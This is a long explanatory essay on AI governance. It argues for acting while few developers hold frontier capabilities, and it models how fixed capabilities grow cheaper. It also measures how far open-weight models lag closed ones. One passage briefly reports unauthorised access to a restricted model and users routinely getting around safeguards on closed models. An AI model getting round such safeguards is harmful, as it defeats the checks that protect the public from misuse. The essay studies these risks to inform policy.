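# Using the period when few developers hold frontier AI capabilities, before those capabilities spread

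## The argument for acting while few developers hold the strongest models

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and almost no one else can afford to. Their models will therefore probably be the first to show new and dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems unaided. Within months or years, the same abilities cost far less to reproduce, and many others have them. Some researchers therefore argue that governments and developers should put defences, security standards, laws and agreements in place before such abilities spread, because much of that work is harder afterwards and some of it would come too late.

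### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company able to train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file and runs the model on servers it controls, so it can refuse requests and cut off customers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody monitors the use. Once the weights are published, a shortage of chips does little to limit who can run the model. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights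 of the top open models take up about one terabyte, and points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 processors can run on a cluster of only a few.

A *fixed capability* is a set level of ability, such as being able to build a working software exploit (code that uses a flaw in a program to gain access) without human help. That level stays the same as the best available model improves. Most of the argument depends on this distinction, because the best model gets more expensive over time while any fixed capability gets cheaper. *Diffusion* is the spread of a fixed capability to more actors, whether they train their own model, download published weights, copy a stronger model's outputs or steal the weights. The *window* for a capability is the period in which only a few developers have it, so that influencing them is still enough to control who can use it.

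The window can't be observed directly, so people measure the *lag*, the time between the first closed model to reach a capability and the first comparable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days, measured from Claude Fable 5.1, made by the American developer Anthropic. The lag only approximates the window. As Raschka notes, a company may have had the capability in private before it released anything, in which case the window was longer. A theft would shorten the window, but benchmarks would not record it.

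### The premises

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few developers.
2. Law, pressure or agreement can change what those few developers do.
3. The same capabilities later spread to many other actors, whether or not the first developers share their models.
4. Useful countermeasures take time to put in place, and some of them need the first developers' help.
5. Some of those countermeasures go on working after the spread.

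Therefore governments, developers and anyone else with influence should start on those countermeasures now.

Acting early is urgent because frontier capabilities spread. If they stayed with the companies that first developed them, governments could take their time. Much of the value of acting early comes from measures that keep working after capabilities spread. A measure that works only by controlling a few companies delays the spread's effects and then stops working. That delay may be worth having, but it is a weaker reason to act.

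Suppose a countermeasure takes *p* months to put in place, work starts *s* months before a capability first appears, and the capability spreads to other developers after a lag of *l* months. The work finishes in time only if *p* is no greater than *s* + *l*. Lags measured in late 2026 were roughly two to seven months, depending on the model and the test. A software patch may be finished in that time, but a new statute or a rebuilt hospital network almost certainly won't be, so work on slow countermeasures has to begin on the basis of a forecast, before the capability appears.

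The five premises support starting worthwhile measures early, but they don't justify a measure whose drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. A critic could therefore accept all five and still reject a licensing scheme, for example.

### How the idea developed

The core of this argument predates the current models. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if machine learning needed less data. Better data efficiency has an *access effect*, in which reaching a given performance takes less data, so more actors can do it. It also has a *performance effect*, in which a given dataset yields more performance, so actors with more data also improve. They concluded that the intuition that firms with large datasets would lose their protection from competitors is only partly right. Deepfakes were their example of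 efficiency making a technology dangerous. A system that needed thousands of hours of footage would disrupt little, but a then-recent one needed as few as 32 video frames. They also remarked, almost in passing, that policymakers have different options in a concentrated industry than in a dispersed one, which is an early form of the argument for acting before capabilities spread.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) extended both effects from data to computing power and added a timeline. They imagine a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. As training gets cheaper, the big spender reaches "Capability X" first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the firm has X, the big spender has something stronger, which may be even more dangerous. In a shorter account,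 *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before others catch up a "critical period". They want governments to use it to gather information from the leading companies and prepare defences. They claim only that overseeing those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

If the companies that spend the most keep leading, each new capability opens a new window in which few developers have it. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) instead expect a single long window. They model a company whose spending multiplies every year against a developer with a constant budget of $1,000. The company's lead widens, peaks and then shrinks, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. They call the period when the lead is large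 a "governance window", in which regulators can aim rules more precisely and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everybody has them. They also call it double-edged, since small groups can accumulate power in the same period. But they are unsure that their model covers systems trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, which can go beyond imitating human text. Frontier training has moved a long way in that direction, so recurring windows seem the better working assumption for now.

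Also in 2025, Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recast the interval as time for society to adapt. A year later, Barnett applied the argument to a different question, whether governments could still restrain AI development in general if they came to want that. Here the window closes when chips are scattered too widely to track, or when training methods improve until small, unmonitored clusters suffice. A single catastrophically dangerous model could also close it, since no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett expects no clear signal before a point of no return and so recommends acting early.

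OpenAI made a narrower appeal in September 2026. It urged Congress to act before adjourning and to place safety requirements on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories", while leaving startups alone and keeping the rules from becoming a policy on open weights. It argued that most open models do not compete at the frontier. That is true, but a model well behind the frontier can still have an ability that was dangerous when frontier models first had it.

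### Who could use the window

Governments have the most direct power, and the US government has used it. In early June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Such orders are possible when they need to reach only two companies, but not when the weights are already on thousands of hard drives. The Lawfare analysis urges the administration to use this period to build its own capacity, starting with technical staff. State legislatures have also acted. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* cites California's SB 53,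 New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as signs of a consensus on frontier safety. Governments can also work through suppliers because, as Barnett points out, a small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips.

Developers decide what to train, how well to guard the weights and whom to serve. They can warn governments about what is coming and lend their strongest models to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos in Project Glasswing. Companies close behind them also make such choices. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes concrete, testable safety criteria for every decision to publish weights.

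Coalitions depend most on the number of actors involved. Pilz and colleagues think a collective pause by frontier developers would probably work only while few actors have the capability in question. Barnett thinks the United States and China could reach an agreement and each bring in their allies, but expects this to get harder as AI development spreads to more countries.

### The position in December 2026

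Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead the field. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation firm, ranks Anthropic's newest model first of 74 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, with a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. In mid-November the firm placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order at the top depends on the measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. The strongest models with published weights are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to run in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By Raschka's count, on 3 December it matched the level a closed model had reached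 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind on 3 December. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish weights.

### What would make each premise false

Dangerous capabilities need not appear first at the developers that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed in the same year. If the tools that matter for biological weapons resemble AlphaFold more than GPT-3, there may be no small group of developers to regulate. Progress made after training could have a similar effect. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that improvements which do not come from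 the base model weaken any regime built around testing that model before deployment. A new technique for running an old open-weight model could make it dangerous everywhere at once, leaving no period when only a few developers hold the capability.

Influence over a few developers achieves little if their models leak. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that a group on Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos during its most restricted trial, and that users keep finding ways around the safeguards on closed models. He thinks such breaches and workarounds spread risk far faster than published weights that take real expertise to modify. The premise would also fail if the companies gained enough political power to block regulation, or if the leading developer were in a country that other countries could not influence. The events of June 2026 are decent evidence that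 a government can influence its own developers within days, but not that it can influence developers elsewhere.

Slower diffusion would lengthen the window without refuting the claim. To refute it, a dangerous capability would have to stay with its first holders for many years. Headline comparisons may understate how far followers lag. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on the older version of the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader. Days later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, 60% of which relies on private test sets or held-out answers, and the gap grew to 12 points. Followers can also lag further in particular skills than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a lag in hacking about twice the three months that separate Kimi from the frontier on Raschka's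 general measure, though the tests and the models differ. The window may therefore be longer than the most quoted figures imply, and longer for some dangers than for others.

Starting early would lose much of its value if defenders could catch up quickly once everyone had the same tools. Supporters of open weights tend to think they could. An August 2026 letter published by Microsoft (2026) treats an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector" as the goal of American policy, and OpenAI holds that open models can help with cybersecurity in particular. Tucker and colleagues had earlier noted that efficiency gives better tools to defenders as well as attackers, and that the net effect on misuse depends on which side the technology favours, how fast defenders adopt it and whose abilities grow faster. It would help to know whether defenders who had early access fixed more, and sooner, than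 those who waited.

The assumption that measures will keep working as capabilities spread is the premise most likely to fail for existing rules. Gundlach and colleagues observe that American and European rules single out models whose training used more than 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can fall below either threshold. Defenses against attacks are more likely to last. Repaired flaws stay repaired as models improve, and a company can screen orders for synthetic DNA, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, whichever model its customer consulted. But they also note that a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Where attackers keep that kind of advantage, they conclude, governments may have to restrict the capability itself.

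## Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier stays expensive

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better training methods need less computation for the same result. Many more developers can therefore afford to reproduce older models. The newest models stay expensive because the leading companies, which benefit from the same improvements, have also raised their budgets.

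### The formal model

Pilz and colleagues put the two reasons into one equation. A developer invests i dollars in training. One function, f_h, converts the dollars into a quantity of computation (h for hardware). Another, f_a, converts the computation into performance, p (a for algorithms):

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance means something developers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing an exploit. More investment raises performance smoothly, but a capability may appear suddenly when performance passes some threshold.

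Both functions improve with time. Suppose $100 million is just enough to reach a certain performance this year. Next year the same sum will buy better performance, which is the performance effect. Since performance rises with investment, reaching this year's level will then take less than $100 million, which is the access effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve shifts. The performance effect is the vertical distance between the old and new curves, and the access effect is the horizontal distance. Progress that makes an old capability cheaper therefore normally improves the leaders' models too. As long as all developers are on the same curve, the one that spends the most has the best model and reaches each new performance threshold first.

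The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now adds almost nothing. The ceiling can also be practical, as when an application only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands and doesn't become more useful with better accuracy on rare words. The access effect continues, so followers approach a level that the leaders can no longer raise. Near a ceiling, defenders therefore can't count on having a better model than their attackers, although a rich company can still run more copies of its model. There is no such ceiling in competitions like algorithmic trading or lawsuits, where the prize goes to whoever is slightly better, so even a tiny lead may be worth paying for.

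The equation also assumes that everyone gets the efficiency gains at the same time, which has become less true. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect private methods to spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them or another company discovers them independently. Several large companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do. Private methods and in-house chips both raise the leader's curve before anyone else's.

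### How fast the cost is falling

Much of the evidence available to Pilz and colleagues came from image classifiers, but newer work covers language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effects of computation, methods shared across the field, and techniques particular to one developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the computation needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5, or a little more than threefold a year.

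Falling chip prices reduce the cost further. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 1.4 a year, based on price trends published in 2022, so the cost would fall by a factor of four to five a year in total. This estimate is rough at best, because the hardware figure is old and the models in the sample predate much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Some developers did much better than the shared trend. Among ten major developers, the smallest model able to reach a fixed, fairly low score needed 50 times less computation than the first model to reach it. Shared and private techniques contributed about equally to that fall. With smaller developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, but some of that apparent efficiency may come from copying stronger models. Mertens and colleagues calculate a model's training computation from its own size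 and the amount of text it learned from, which leaves out the computation used to train any stronger model that served as its teacher.

At the frontier, spending on computation mattered far more than better methods. The computation used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period. Scale accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end. A follower with better methods could therefore match an old score with a fraction of the original computation, but could not easily set a new best score without a very large cluster of chips.

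Frontier budgets have not risen steadily, however. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than it used for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, laboratories put their limited computation into post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, because it was producing large returns. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more computation again.

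### How long a follower waits

Suppose a capability costs C dollars to produce when it first appears, and a follower can spend B dollars. If the cost falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years it is C/a^t. If the follower's budget grows by a factor of b each year, it is by then B × b^t. The follower can afford the capability when the two are equal, that is, when (ab)^t = C/B. Taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

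t = ln(C/B) / ln(ab)

In an illustrative example with round numbers that describe no actual model, a capability first costs $1 billion, a follower has $50 million, and the cost falls threefold a year. The follower can afford the capability after 2.7 years if its budget stays constant, or after 1.7 years if its budget doubles every year. The table shows some variations.

| Case (illustration only) | C | B | a | b | Wait in years |
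|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant budget | $1 billion | $50 million | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Budget doubles every year | $1 billion | $50 million | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Leaders keep some methods private | $1 billion | $50 million | 2 | 1 | 4.3 |
| An individual | $1 billion | $50,000 | 3 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Copying cuts the cost to a tenth | $100 million | $50 million | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so large differences in wealth produce fairly modest differences in waiting time. The individual has a thousandth of the company's money but waits only a little over three times as long. Obstacles have a limited effect for the same reason. If export controls doubled the price of computation for the follower with a constant $50 million, its wait would grow by less than eight months. The rate at which efficiency gains reach followers matters more, since a fall from a = 3 to a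 = 2 adds about a year and a half.

These waits are much longer than the lags of a few months measured in late 2026. At a = 3, a follower with a constant budget would wait only six months if that budget were almost 60% of what the leader spent. A few followers may have that much money. The others must have found a way to avoid repeating the leader's work.

### Copying instead of waiting

A follower can cut its costs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It then doesn't have to pay for everything the leader tried and learned. If distillation cut the cost to a tenth, the follower with $50 million would wait about seven months instead of 2.7 years. The tenfold saving is an assumption, and the copy may well lack some of the original's abilities, but any saving from distillation reduces the initial cost in the formula.

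Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. In the illustration, an individual would have to wait nine years to afford the training run. But if the company with $50 million trains the model after 2.7 years and publishes the weights, the individual has the capability that day. For a government, the relevant wait therefore lasts until a developer has the capability and is willing to publish it. The wait ends immediately if the leader publishes its own weights or has them stolen.

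The remaining cost is running the model, and this has been falling even faster than the cost of training. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given quality of output falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. They also point out that when developers balance a model's size against its training data most efficiently, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. If lower prices let a user run a model ten times larger, that user benefits from a training run a hundred times bigger that somebody else paid for.

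### Whether cheap models converge on expensive ones

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, large spenders can stay ahead indefinitely unless they meet a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues argue that for language models there effectively is one. Their measure is *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Loss follows a scaling law:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

C is now the computation used in training, not a cost in dollars. A and α are constants, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. With their value of 0.155 for α, ten times more computation removes about 30% of the removable loss. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, a smaller amount.

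They then compare two developers. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year), so the effective computation of a developer with a constant budget grows about fourfold annually. The other developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective computation grows fourteenfold. With these numbers, the richer developer's lead peaks a little over three years after the constant-budget developer could last afford to train the world's best model. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years. The shape of the curve therefore implies that the two eventually converge, but the estimated date is unreliable.

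The evidence available in 2025 was inconclusive about whether cheaper models were catching up with the best ones. The best models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were rapidly approaching the performance of the best models at any price. But when models were compared by size, as a stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or even wider.

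A bigger problem is that loss may be the wrong measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after their initial training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Even if cheap models matched expensive ones on loss, their capabilities could still differ greatly.

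All three researchers who made the original argument have since helped to revise it. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask which measures of performance would eventually show no gap between a developer whose spending grows exponentially and one whose spending doesn't. They prove that any measure with an upper limit has this property, because both developers approach the same limit. For a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. That is so slow that, in practice, the gap lasts unless the measure has an upper limit. For example, if one developer's computation grows fourteenfold a year and another's fourfold, the logarithm of the first grows almost twice as fast as the logarithm of the second, and taking the logarithm again still leaves a constant difference.

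The same ability can often be measured both on a scale with a maximum and on one without. Take a coding task made up of many steps, each with a small chance of error. The chance of finishing a fixed task can't exceed 100%, and cheap models will get close to that in time. Another measure is the length of task a model can finish half the time. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles that length, which has no obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers, one who checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right, and another who wants to hand over the longest task possible. The first will eventually see little reason to pay for a frontier model, while the second will keep wanting one. In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so more computation doesn't help against a human opponent, though it still makes a chess program stronger.

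These results concern the long run. On a measure with a limit, the gap still widens before it closes, and that can take years. The results also depend on the leaders continuing to multiply their spending, which they can do only if revenue keeps pace. If revenue stalled, the gap in computation itself might shrink, and followers would catch up for that reason instead.

### Innovations that only pay off at scale

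The wait-time formula uses the same yearly efficiency gain for every developer, but a small developer may gain less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements in training methods into *compute-independent* innovations, which help small and large training runs about equally, and *compute-dependent* innovations, which do little for small runs, or even harm them, but become valuable as runs grow. The paper compares innovations by their *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the computation an older method needs to reach a given performance divided by the computation the new method needs to reach it.

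The paper classes the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, as compute-dependent and estimates its gain at 20 to 50 times. It also classes mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of a large model work on each token, as compute-dependent, with a gain of around seven times. Its compute-independent examples include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one of the transformer's main calculations. In the paper's own experiments with very small models, the compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. These results fit the theory but don't show the large gains at scale, and the paper's evidence for those gains comes from other people's work.

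More direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, seemed to matter equally at every scale.

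The measured gain then depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A company that measures the gain on its newest and biggest model will report a fourfold improvement. Davidson is discussing whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, but the point also applies to the spread of capabilities. A hobbyist who reads that algorithms have become four times more efficient may get only a 10% improvement in a small training run.

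But this gives the leaders little protection from well-funded rivals. DeepSeek used mixture of experts in its V3 model and reported training it in 2.8 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model from Meta, took 30.8 million on better chips. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but a developer that can train a model of that size can use methods that need scale. Universities, hobbyists and small groups are the ones at a disadvantage, and they can download weights from other developers.

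Followers can also download better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that better data did more than better model designs to make training more efficient after 2019, though it warns against concluding that the designs mattered little. By 2025, open collections of training text were far larger and much more carefully filtered than the one used to train GPT-2.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026

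Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest its models have begun to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the *log-perplexity* of the company's models after *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns in this way to every token in a test text. Gundlach and colleagues use the same kind of loss, and OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code.

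Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is hard to reconcile with steady progress before and after the break. Under the scaling law above, loss should fall more and more slowly if effective computation grows at a constant rate. If OpenAI's effective computation had been growing fourfold a year before the break, a line seven times steeper would imply growth of almost 20,000-fold a year afterwards, which is not credible. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, the implied growth would be about 18-fold, which is credible. OpenAI's slow pretraining progress before 2026 therefore probably explains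 a good part of the contrast.

Other evidence supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is a period of catching up that can't continue for long. The test may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports a worry, which he does not share, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. A larger share of code in the training data would also lower the loss on a test made of code.

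The figures don't show whether followers' costs are falling faster, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computation used in training. If OpenAI mainly spent more on computation, a fixed capability costs its followers as much as before, and they have further to go to reach the frontier. If it found better methods, the cost has already fallen for OpenAI and will fall for others as the methods spread. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figures also omit reinforcement learning. Much of the recent progress came from it.

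A longer-lasting lead could come from AI that improves AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Pilz and colleagues had already considered this case, in which the leaders could use their best models to improve efficiency, keep the results private and pull further ahead. In the wait-time formula, *a* would then stay low for followers however fast the leaders improved. But a follower on a constant budget could still eventually reach a fixed capability unless *a* fell to 1, which would mean no shared progress in chips or algorithms.

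### Which influence fades and which may last

The type of harm affects how long it is enough to regulate only a few developers. Some harms require only a certain level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, or guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Once one model can do these things, a better model may add little danger, and cheaper models will eventually be able to do them too. Chip restrictions delay this but don't prevent it. Other harms keep growing as models improve, because an attacker can hit more targets, exploit flaws faster or adapt better to an active defender. For these harms, the newest models may remain more dangerous than those of developers who are behind, and also more useful for defence.

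Influence over a fixed capability therefore fades, and it can end in a day if someone publishes the weights of a model that has the capability. For example, if three companies promised to withhold exploit-writing, their promise would stop protecting anyone once a fourth developer published a model that could write exploits. Influence over the newest models could last much longer if frontier training stays too expensive for most developers or the leaders keep their best methods to themselves. An agreement with the same three companies to test each new model before release could still cover the most capable systems in five years.

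## How long capabilities have taken to reach open-weight models

In 2025 and 2026, most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models fell between two and ten months. Some of that variation is real, since the lag differs between skills, but much of it comes from how researchers measure the lag.

### How to measure a lag

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The first closed model above that score in Epoch AI's list of record-holders is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The lag between the two releases was 153 days, or about five months.

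The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It grew this way for Kimi K3.1 Pro during November. The lag also varies a lot between releases. Raschka finds a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days. Suppose every new open-weight model were three months behind at release and a new one came out every two months. The lag would grow from three months to five between releases, and the daily average would be four.

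The lags also cover only capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. DeepSeek-R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), so o1-preview's level of ability stayed closed for that long. A model released today may be harder to match, particularly if it is an unusually large improvement, and its lag won't enter the figures until an open-weight model matches it.

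### General ability

In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, on which the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months, so the increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

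For the later estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. The open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples.

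This rule favors open-weight models. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months. Most people who read that open models are "four months behind" probably assume something closer to the stricter rule.

The lag also depends on whose models are compared. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That comparison leaves out American open-weight models, which were further ahead of the Chinese ones before mid-2024. A government worried about a particular rival may therefore have more time than one worried about anyone who can download a model.

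### Converting points into months

The gap of 8 points is a difference in ability on a given day. To convert it into time, divide it by the speed at which the frontier is moving:

months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 14 points per year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes 6.9 months. Models without reasoning had gained only 6 points per year, a rate at which 8 points would take 16 months. The slower trend no longer describes the frontier, so anyone who still uses it will greatly overestimate how much time there is.

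Release dates support the faster trend. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, scored more than 8 points above GPT-5 in early March 2026, just under seven months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, but GPT-5.5 wasn't the first model at its level. The trend, the release dates and the stricter version of Epoch AI's test all give six or seven months, so the headline figure of four months is the outlier.

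The conversion will change again if the frontier speeds up, as it seems to have done. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If, for illustration, the frontier were now gaining 28 points a year, twice its earlier speed, 8 points would equal only about three and a half months, and followers who stayed six months behind would be 14 points behind.

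A hospital or software company can use the lag in months to estimate how long it has before attackers can download a model with a given ability. The gap in points roughly measures how much better the defenders' best closed model is than the attackers' best open-weight one. When frontier models improve faster, the gap in points can grow even if the lag in months does not, which gives defenders a bigger advantage but no more time.

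### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks set score thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each threshold. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. In both groups it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

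The likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers adjust their models to do well on well-known tests. Closed developers can do this too, but the difference between the two results suggests that open-weight developers do it more. Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking its figure is too low.

The private results have problems too, most of which make the lag look longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, a nominally private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores. Many benchmarks also cover more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck.

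It's reasonable to infer from all this that open-weight models lag by six to eight months in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag on a test about assembling IKEA furniture, which developers have little reason to prepare for. AI models' scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. The test uses only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, so it's weak evidence by itself.

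Unreleased models put the true frontier further ahead of open-weight models than Epoch AI's estimates show. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. An unreleased model gives outsiders more time only if the developer tells them about it or lets them use it. Otherwise, their time starts when the model becomes public.

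### Hacking

General indices can be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, but in a joint British and American test of hacking it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It is better to measure the lag in a dangerous skill such as hacking directly.

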